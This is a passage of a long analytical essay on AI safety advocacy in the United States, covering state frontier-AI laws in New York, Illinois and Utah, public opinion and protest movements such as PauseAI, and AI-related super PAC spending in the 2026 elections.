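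The new text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no longer forbids the release of dangerous models, but it goes further than California's SB 53 in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a second violation can cost $3 million. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners with the state and renew it every two years. They must also pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law and can write detailed rules. Unlike SB 53, the act has no section on whistleblowers.

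### Illinois adds audits

Illinois passed the third law, SB 315, in 2026. Dougherty reports that no House member voted against the bill and that only five senators, all Republicans, did. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The law is recognisably a copy of California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses almost the same words to define catastrophic risk, as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

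The Illinois law's one large addition is an annual independent audit, which large developers must arrange from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says neither California nor New York has anything similar. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements because there were no national standards to apply.

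Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, pointed out another limit, which is that the auditor checks only whether a company is following its own safety framework. A developer could follow its framework fully and still release something dangerous. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked compliance with all of the developer's safety duties, including the duty of reasonable care.

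California's SB 813 and AB 1405 of September 2026 address part of TechNet's complaint, that nobody has settled who is fit to judge an AI developer. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The original SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify the models of developers that volunteered. Those versions would have made audits more trustworthy without requiring any developer to have one.

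Each enacted law required slightly more of developers than the one before. New York shortened the reporting deadline and created an office to administer the law. Illinois adopted the shorter deadline and the higher penalties, protected whistleblowers and added audits. DLA Piper (2026) nevertheless describes the three laws as very similar apart from the audits. None restored SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, or its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

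### A Republican bill fails in Utah

The three states that passed these laws all had Democratic governors. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work in sales at Google, tried to pass a similar law in Utah, which his party controls.

His bill, HB 286, used SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It would also have required a child protection plan from companies whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and could be expected to attract children. A House committee approved the bill without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

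On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill went no further. Broadband Breakfast says it died in the Senate, while *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) says Fiefia withdrew it.

The letter shows how a hostile federal government can stop a state law just by persuading legislators of the president's party, without going to court or waiting for Congress. Most of the bill's duties were no heavier than California's, but asking for little did not protect it. The child protection plan did not help either, although Trump's order had exempted child-safety laws from the federal override he wanted. The White House may have been especially keen to stop a Republican state from joining the others, because that would have made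 AI safety harder to dismiss as a Democratic cause.

In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Defying the White House didn't end his career, which may reassure other Republicans who fear the White House more than their own voters. The result is poor evidence that voters wanted his bill, because they may have chosen him for reasons unconnected with AI. Fiefia told a panel in December that he would bring the bill back in the next session, and that Utah lawmakers were considering making audits compulsory.

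### Has disclosure changed anything?

Supporters of small laws hope that disclosure will be useful in itself, because officials learn what the companies know about their models and outsiders can hold a company to its published promises. Before SB 53, a developer could quietly ignore its safety framework, but now it risks a penalty for doing so.

There is little evidence yet about how well this works. California's law was the only one of the three in force in 2026. New York's starts in January 2027. Illinois's rules on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers start then too, but the state doesn't require developers to have a framework or an audit until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California must publish its first summary of incidents from January 2027, without naming the companies. The incident reports themselves are exempt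 from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has reported everything it should.

An early dispute hints at how enforcement might go. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog that had also received one of OpenAI's subpoenas, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

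A small watchdog could claim that a company had broken the law by breaking a written promise, which it could not have done two years earlier. But the company had written the promise itself, and an unclear sentence gave the company a defence. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, so a watchdog's complaint can lead to one only if that office takes it up.

### A base to build on, or a ceiling

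Small laws can also serve as precedents. Illinois legislators could copy a tested text and tell nervous colleagues that the largest companies already operated under most of its rules. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that they have in effect set a national standard.

A precedent can also lower ambitions. New York's legislature had passed a much stronger bill than California's SB 53, and Hochul used SB 53 as the model for weakening it. She might have rejected the original bill anyway, as Newsom had rejected SB 1047, but SB 53 gave her a respectable alternative that the industry could accept. This case is the best evidence for the view that weak laws reduce the pressure for strong ones.

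Illinois is evidence against that view. Its legislators went beyond California within ten months, with the support of companies that SB 53 had already made comfortable with regulation. Campaigners also kept pushing after the law passed. Wisor called it a huge step forward and immediately asked for outside judgements on whether models were ready for release. But the states have not returned to liability. A series of disclosure laws may have led politicians to see disclosure as a reasonable demand and anything more as extreme.

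SB 53 requires a California department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers. Updating them could keep the law from becoming obsolete if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, but it would not add any duties.

### Something to trade in Washington

Congress could also use the state laws in bargaining over a federal one. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act in the US House would stop states from imposing their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. However, a November summary by one of its sponsors said more protective state laws could stand. If a federal law preempted the state laws but only matched SB 53, Congress could claim to have replaced them fairly, but Illinois would lose its audit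 requirement and no state could add anything stronger.

Even friendly state politicians may accept a trade of this kind. Fiefia told the December panel that states should keep control of issues such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handled catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division would leave his most popular causes with the states and give the federal government the subject safety advocates care about most. Whether the advocates gained would depend on how strong the federal law was.

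But without state laws, advocates would have nothing to bargain with. At the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. If legislators took that approach, each state that went further would lead to a stronger federal law. Industry representatives already want a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade association, told the panel that inconsistent rules were especially hard on smaller businesses. State laws give such companies a reason to ask Congress for legislation, though they may ask for a weak law.

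### Leicht's warning

Leicht expected state campaigns to do the movement more harm than good. In early 2025, he listed support for broad state AI bills, or another fight like the one over SB 1047, among the "politically poisoned wins" that advocates should refuse. He thought opponents would blame the safety movement for every unpopular clause in such laws and every start-up the laws drove away, which would make it harder for advocates to change their agenda later. He suggested that they might publicly distance themselves from state bills. He argued that the reward didn't justify the risk, because a law in a state like Texas was very unlikely to influence how the most powerful AI turned out.

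In December 2024, he observed in Tech Policy Press that many critics of SB 1047 had stayed hostile even after the bill's sponsors made real concessions. He predicted that the critics would organise faster next time because they now knew each other and had practised their arguments.

That prediction was only partly right. Parts of the industry did organise, and tried to get Washington to override the states. But Leicht underestimated what larger concessions could achieve. OpenAI fought SB 1047 but later supported SB 315. The revenue threshold also addresses his worry about start-ups, because a company with less than $500 million in annual revenue is exempt from most of the duties. SB 53 was hardly the repeat of SB 1047 he had warned against, so advocates arguably avoided some of the danger by asking for less.

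His doubt about the reward is harder to answer. California matters far more to AI than Texas does, and its law covers the companies that matter. But neither that law nor its two successors would stop a developer from releasing a model it considered dangerous, unless the developer had promised in its own framework not to release such a model.

In 2024, Leicht favored building public institutions before seeking binding rules, because new institutions attract less opposition and their advice carries weight when politicians become interested again. New York's law may do some of this. Its AI office will have steady funding from the companies and see their confidential risk assessments. From 2028, it will also publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the law.

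## Building a public movement

A government that dislikes AI rules can ignore a briefing without losing anything. Advocates who want a public movement hope to change that. They expect worried people to join organisations that arrange marches, letters and phone calls, which will convince politicians that voters will punish them for doing nothing. This is an outside strategy, because the pressure comes from people who hold no office. But people may worry without joining anything, the members may be too few for politicians to notice, and politicians who do notice may respond with something other than rules on catastrophic risk.

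### Approval without urgency

Since 2023, most people in American and British polls have said they want AI slowed or regulated. The table gives the wording of several questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's figure comes from Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and the King's College London figure comes from ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. Gallup's figure comes from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder.

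| Date | Pollster and country | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | YouGov, United States | A pause on AI research | 58–61%, depending on wording |
| August 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, United States | Going "slowly and deliberately" with AI | 82% |
| 2025 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain | Laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% |
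| October 2025 | Gallup, United States | Rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| May 2026 | King's College London, Britain | Close regulation of AI companies, even if that slows development | about two-thirds |

People can give these answers without committing to anything, and the results depend on the polling method. When the think tank Rethink Priorities repeated YouGov's question about a pause, only 51 per cent supported one.

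Salience is harder to measure, but one way is to see whether people think of AI without a prompt. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked respondents to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Only 9 per cent named AI, about as many as named natural disasters, while 58 per cent named climate change and 42 per cent named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The question wasn't about voting, but if AI rarely occurs to people who are already thinking about extinction, few of them are likely to raise it with their MP.

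AI as a whole has become much more prominent since then, as the American exit poll of November 2026 suggested, but concern about catastrophe may not have grown with it. The essay on extinction cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. The survey found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, although campaigners were talking about the danger more.

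### What makes people act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has looked at both AI safety campaigners and the public they hope to recruit. In 2025 it found that the movement barely existed. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) puts the share of global AI funding that goes to civic safety initiatives at less than 0.1 per cent. It describes the campaigning groups as small, concentrated in the richer countries, and divided between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. In a 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence, the lab wrote that the climate movement had turned scattered local worries into one global demand, whereas AI protests, such as those over facial recognition, had stayed local.

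The lab then ran an experiment to find out which worries turn into action. In March 2026 it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act on them. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. On an index running up to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

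*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations for the weak response to warnings of extinction: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't picture how the threat would affect their own lives. These obstacles don't arise when a chatbot harms a child or a data centre raises the electricity bill.

The experiment has limits, though. It took place in one country, and signing a petition at the end of a survey is much easier than attending meetings for a year. Participants' written answers also showed more anger about child safety that week, when a scandal over AI-generated sexual images was in the news, so a later trial might rank the harms differently. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included plans for an American study as well, but according to the essay on extinction, no comparable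 American experiment exists.

Advocates may still have reason to mention extinction despite this finding. ControlAI used it to win over parliamentarians, though in 45-minute briefings that gave them time to get used to the idea. The essay also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. A campaign could therefore start with jobs or children and raise catastrophic risk later, although nobody has shown that people who join over one issue will work on the other.

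### PauseAI, Stop AI and the hunger strikes

PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning about the risk of extinction from AI, wants to halt the development of frontier models. It has national branches and local groups, and forbids its members to break the law. Anyone who accepts the group's solution may join, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. Its American branch held a conference in Washington in 2026, which an attendee describes in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) as the first of its kind.

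Recruiting has been slow. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in 2024 that its protests were often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". PauseAI DC's event page for its *DC March for an AI Treaty*, from the Capitol to the State Department, lists seven attendees.

Writing to a representative is easier than marching. MIRI, the research institute where Scher works, asks readers to tell their representatives to push for an international pause. Signing Team Human's statement *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for a global slowdown, is easier still. Online creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers between them ask their fans to sign, and the site uses Americans' postal codes to send each signature to the right member of Congress. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures in Washington and Brussels in autumn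 2026. The statement could reach far more people than any march, but politicians learn little from a signature because signing takes only ten seconds.

Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, uses civil disobedience and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. One of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in 2025. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), he had already been an activist on climate and other issues and had fasted for two weeks in April 2022. Around the same time as the Anthropic strike, Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office, and a few others joined in, including in India. Trazzi told Transformer that a company can ignore a one-day protest, so he wanted to come every day and be annoying.

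The hunger strikers made their demands of companies rather than governments, and campaigners claim one result. According to Stop The AI Race, which Trazzi later founded, the DeepMind protest mainly demanded that the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, support a pause if other companies paused too. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would be open to that. Nobody has shown that the protest influenced him, and he did not commit his company to anything. Other advocates object to all hunger strikes because a fast doesn't explain why AI might be an emergency to people who don't already think it is.

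### How many people have marched

Turnout at protests has grown from a handful of people to a few hundred. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a broader group, and others, and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI (PauseAI, 2026). By comparison, a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures.

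IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in September after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Hundreds marched there on 21 November, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). By the end of November the prime minister was warning of a tipping point, but the known influences on him were expert briefings and a cyberattack rather than the march.

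San Francisco's marches have been smaller. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that dozens of people marched on 17 September and asked the city to declare an AI state of emergency. About 150 marched in mid-November, days before a meeting between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping, to demand that the US and China negotiate a ban on superintelligence. enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»* adds that the organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin.

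The most ambitious plan is a march on Washington to demand an international treaty against superintelligence. Its organisers think a small march would send the wrong message, so they will set a date only if 100,000 people pledge to come (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, *March to Stop Superintelligence*). They had 1,056 pledges at the end of May 2026, and in August MIRI's website still described the march as conditional.

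The wording of the pledge may have put some people off. The organisers say they believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. In the discussion under *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, one sympathiser disliked "We believe" statements that seemed to be made on behalf of everyone on the march, but might have come anyway.

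Broader marches can draw attention away from extinction risk. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) describes its writer's mixed feelings about marching in February beside people with other complaints, some of which, such as water use, he considered dumb. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI. Pull the Plug called another London march for 5 December. Its sign-up page, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, offered separate blocs for climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+ and trade union marchers, and listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright and pollution, but not extinction.

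A precise demand can attract people who would not join a general protest. In July, Stop The AI Race asked only that the head of each major AI company publicly commit to a pause if every other major company credibly did the same. Sloan writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he joined because he admired this demand, and would have stayed home if the march had been against AI in general.

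### Warnings from inside the companies

AI company employees have also spoken out. In July 2026 some of them issued an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay on slowing frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed its ideas.

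Unlike the marches, these events got the White House's attention, but the response was hostile. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, an attack on the campaign, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that Vance asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation. Dossier answers that they want to burden smaller competitors with rules. Ordinary voters are harder to accuse of that motive than company executives, which is one of the better arguments for having a movement.

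Insiders have more credibility as witnesses than marchers do. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity could lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, which is roughly what PauseAI wants. In the post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, she asked how many more engineers and scientists had to warn Congress, but she didn't mention marchers.

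### The 3.5 per cent claim

Activists often say that a peaceful movement succeeds once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. *You should come to the AI protest* traces the claim to the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones were about twice as likely to succeed. Chenoweth later noticed that almost none of the campaigns in the data had failed if their peak participation reached 3.5 per cent of the population.

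In the United States 3.5 per cent is about 12 million people, and in Britain about 2.4 million. The AI marches have drawn hundreds. Even the "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration on 18 October 2025 fell short, with a turnout of nearly 7 million, or about 2 per cent of Americans, according to Caplin News' *Thousands turn out for D.C. ‘No Kings’ protest*.

The larger problem is that Chenoweth and Stephan studied campaigns to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence. Such campaigns can succeed when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying orders, and huge crowds encourage them to stop. An AI safety campaign needs officials to write a complicated law and then enforce it for years, and a treaty would need foreign governments to do the same. An elected government can usually wait for a march to end. The figure is also a pattern in past cases, which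 doesn't show that a campaign's size caused its success. Very few campaigns got that big, and people may have joined some of them because they were already winning.

Campaigns over regulation make better comparisons. *Go Mobilize*, a study of protests against genetically modified crops, credits the protests with a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s. Much like AI campaigners, the protesters faced powerful companies and had no clear disaster to point to. A critic replies in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that governments had less to lose by restricting crops. He compares AI to the railways because it promises enormous profits and looks vital to national competitiveness. He would rather it looked like CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but thinks that requires a clear scientific consensus about the danger. He also thinks a government that merely wants to calm the public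 will choose the wrong policy.

### The case for staying small

Some of the strongest opponents of a mass movement share its fears. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a large movement can't change its demands as quickly as the technology changes. If it had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, its main demand would be unworkable today. A crowd that has marched for a proposal can't drop it in a week once it is outdated, as a few experts can. He also expects a broad movement to fall for crude ideas, and thinks officials will start to associate serious organisations with what they see as "crackpot protesters".

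Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism to work on AI safety, told Transformer he also fears that alliances with broader anti-AI groups would let passionate people with a poor grasp of the subject take over. Felix De Simone, PauseAI US's organising director, worries more about partisanship. Climate change became a Democratic cause in the United States, and he wants to avoid that with AI "at all costs".

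Stop The AI Race has so far avoided the problem Leicht describes. In July it wanted company heads to promise a conditional pause, and by November it was calling for a treaty between the US and China. Neither demand depends on a particular model or amount of computing power, so neither will become obsolete as quickly as the ones he mentions. But the group is tiny, and his argument is about what happens when a movement grows.

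Supporters of a movement reply that advocates have already tried to influence government through experts. Advocates working inside government helped bring about Biden's executive order, the British AI institute and parts of the EU's AI Act, but Trump then revoked the order, and the EU began to weaken and delay its law. The officials who had listened to the experts had no voters demanding that the rules stay. De Simone adds that advocates shouldn't trust the industry. He says some people in AI safety still see certain companies as the good guys, although all the frontier companies are in the same race.

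The reply is convincing about the weakness of access under an unreceptive government, but it doesn't prove that a movement would do better. According to the essay on extinction, the most-cited study of whether American policy follows public opinion looked at nearly 1,800 policy questions and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect, while organised interests and elites had a good deal of influence. The essay argues that this describes quiet politics, and that money counts for less once an issue decides elections. Gun control is a difficult case for that theory, because large and persistent protests have changed American federal law very little. Still, the study is a reason to organise people who already agree instead of just measuring their opinions. In *The Loud Minority*, which *You should come to the AI protest* also cites, the political scientist Daniel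 Gillion treats protest as a signal that affects how legislators vote.

Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against the slave trade. It opposed an industry that much of the economy depended on, and combined lobbying in Parliament with growing public support. But it took longer than advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years can wait. The campaign founded its committee in 1787, Parliament banned the trade 20 years later, and full abolition took about three decades more.

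### Threats and violence

If people believe that a few companies are about to kill everyone, some of them may decide that violence is justified. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. Reports described the activist as a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI publicly condemned violence.

A more serious case followed in 2026, when reporters found that a man accused of a violent attack had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to a fictional war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Posting on an open server doesn't make someone a member, and nothing in the reporting suggests that PauseAI encouraged him. Opponents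 can still use the connection, and experiments on other causes have found that extreme tactics reduce public support.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that safety advocates rebuked the attack, while some people who dislike AI for other reasons celebrated it. It argues that such an attack was a foreseeable result of experts raising the alarm before they had a broad base of ordinary supporters. A single case can't test that claim, and a bigger movement would also contain more people its leaders can't control. Staying small wouldn't remove the danger either, because books, interviews and newspapers already carry the warnings. An organisation can at least give frightened people something lawful to do, and its moderators can report threats.

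## Spending on elections

Advocates march to convince politicians that voters care about AI. By spending on elections, they can threaten or protect politicians' jobs directly, and American safety advocates tried this on a large scale in 2026.

Donors can change policy by replacing legislators who oppose AI rules with ones who support them, but this is slow, since ten new members make up less than 2 per cent of Congress. Their spending can also influence legislators who keep their seats, because they see what happens to their colleagues. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, makes this point in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026). Industry donors want politicians to fear an attack if they push for AI rules without consulting the industry, while safety donors want them to expect help if they lead the push.

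### The crypto model and its copies

Advocates spend on elections mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Groups often pair a super PAC with a non-profit, which can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

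The cryptocurrency industry combined these tactics in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) describes how its super PAC, Fairshake, built up a huge fund, attacked candidates who opposed the regulations it wanted, and spent freely on friendly candidates in both parties. Fairshake passes money to one committee for conservatives and another for progressives, according to a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed.

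Leading the Future copied this plan in August 2025. It wants a single national set of AI rules instead of state laws. Its biggest donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, used to be Fairshake's spokesman. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

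Copying the cryptocurrency industry's strategy had a weakness, which *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) identified early. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, but many were already angry about AI. Perhaps for this reason, some of the network's advertisements avoided the subject. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that the network's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, did not mention AI directly. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that another called Gober a "MAGA warrior", while one for Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, said he had "fought back against MAGA". Winning with advertisements like these does not show a candidate what voters think of AI.

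The safety movement responded with Public First, founded in late 2025 by two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First too has a committee for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans, and a non-profit, Public First Action. Gage reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit $40 million.

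### What the groups spent

NDTV Profit reported after the November elections that ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed for Congress had won. The group said it had spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed had won, with two races still uncalled.

Official filings show much less. Gage uses FEC records of independent expenditures, money that groups spend directly for or against a candidate. By 6 November these came to $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for Public First and the other groups that favour regulation. At least $18.6 million of the spending Public First claims is therefore missing from that count. The difference may be issue advertising, running costs or spending that had not yet been recorded.

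Other totals differ because they count different things. For example, Leading the Future moved $20 million to its two party committees in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Adding that transfer to the committees' later spending counts the same money twice.

### Why win rates mislead

Candidates backed by the industry group Leading the Future won 85 per cent of the time, and those backed by Public First won 59 per cent. This gap overstates the industry's relative success, because Leading the Future mostly chose people who were going to win anyway.

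Gage counts only three competitive general elections that the network entered, and it lost all three. The biggest loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million there on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The network did better in Florida, where Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it had helped in the primary, held a closely fought seat.

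Leading the Future won one of those four races and 40 of the other 44, which mainly shows that it could identify safe seats. A Senate race in Mississippi was also close, but nobody had called it yet. White (2026) similarly finds, in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, that most of the combined AI and crypto money in competitive races went to losers.

The Democratic wave also distorts the results. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and all three of the network's candidates who lost competitive races were Republicans. Far larger spending failed in the same way. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. Leading the Future's spending might have looked very successful in a good year for Republicans.

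Money is more likely to decide a primary than a general election, because primary voters can't simply choose their usual party. In a safe seat, the primary winner almost always goes on to Congress. Both networks acted on this, spending $50.7 million on primaries. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

Both groups did well in early primaries. CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, with two still to face voters, and that Public First had lost only one race out of 11. But many of these candidates were incumbents, who usually win. Public First's $1.6 million for Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina may have mattered more, since she faced a serious progressive challenger. NDTV Profit says Foushee won narrowly, whereas Miller and colleagues say she won easily, so the effect of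 the spending is uncertain even in this race.

Helping a candidate win a primary also achieves little if the candidate then loses the general election. Leading the Future helped Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary in North Carolina and supported Aaron Flint in one in Montana, but both lost in November. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had called Flint's district reliably Republican.

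### The campaign against Alex Bores

Nearly half of the two networks' primary money went to one race, for an open House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was one of the candidates. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, although he was far behind in a crowded Democratic field. Bores welcomed the attack and told Weigel that the group sounded "terrified" that he would stand up to it.

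Think Big spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and other safety groups brought the total supporting him to $19 million, by Rogelberg's count. On 23 June 2026 he lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had started as the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

Safety groups outspent the industry by more than two to one but lost. The industry gained little, however, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also wanted a moratorium on data centres. According to an article on Encode AI's website, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that Leading the Future should arguably have supported Bores. On election night Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them.

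Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack and that the backlash had brought him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Publicity from the attack probably helped. But Calvin's group was on Bores's side, and Calvin's explanation leaves out $19 million of spending in support of Bores, whose effect nobody can separate from that of the publicity.

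The race may have hurt Leading the Future more than it hurt Bores. After an outcry from OpenAI's employees, Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October he would not give again. The same month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The result could discourage or encourage other politicians. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could draw an $8 million attack campaign, and that the last candidate to face one lost. The legislator also knows that safety groups will spend heavily in response, and that Doug Fiefia won his Utah primary the same day after openly defying the industry. Kovacevich doubts that there will be another fight like it.

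### Wiener, Rutinel and the Republicans who lost

Two other candidates who had written state AI laws won with Public First's support. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a swing seat there after making that work central to his campaign.

Their victories are weak evidence that money sways elections, since San Francisco elects Democrats in any year and Rutinel benefited from the national wave. The victories are better evidence that sponsoring an AI law doesn't ruin a political career. The two men will also bring Congress experience of negotiating an AI law with the companies it covers, which most members lack.

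Gage names four Democrats whom Public First supported in the general election, including Wiener and Rutinel, and all four won. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. One of the losers, Scott Singer, ran against Moskowitz in Florida, another race in which Public First and Leading the Future had helped opposing candidates.

The wave probably explains most of this difference, but the difference is still a problem for Public First's plan. Carson and Stewart wanted champions in both parties because a law that only Democrats support will struggle to get 60 votes in the Senate, but most of the winners they funded are Democrats.

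The plan is hard partly because a group that wants Republicans on its side may have to defend politicians whom voters see as friends of the technology industry. Opponents attacked Ricketts, the Republican who won, for supporting tax giveaways to Meta, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026).

### Making AI money toxic

Two newer groups tried to make the industry's support a liability. Guardrails Alliance launched in June with money from AI company employees and two teachers' unions. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Both groups mainly attack candidates rather than promote their own.

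Tomorrow Together targeted six candidates in the general election and Guardrails Alliance targeted five. Both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten candidates in total, and all of them lost. The record is less impressive because nine were Republicans in a terrible year for their party. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, but one race isn't enough to show that AI money caused it.

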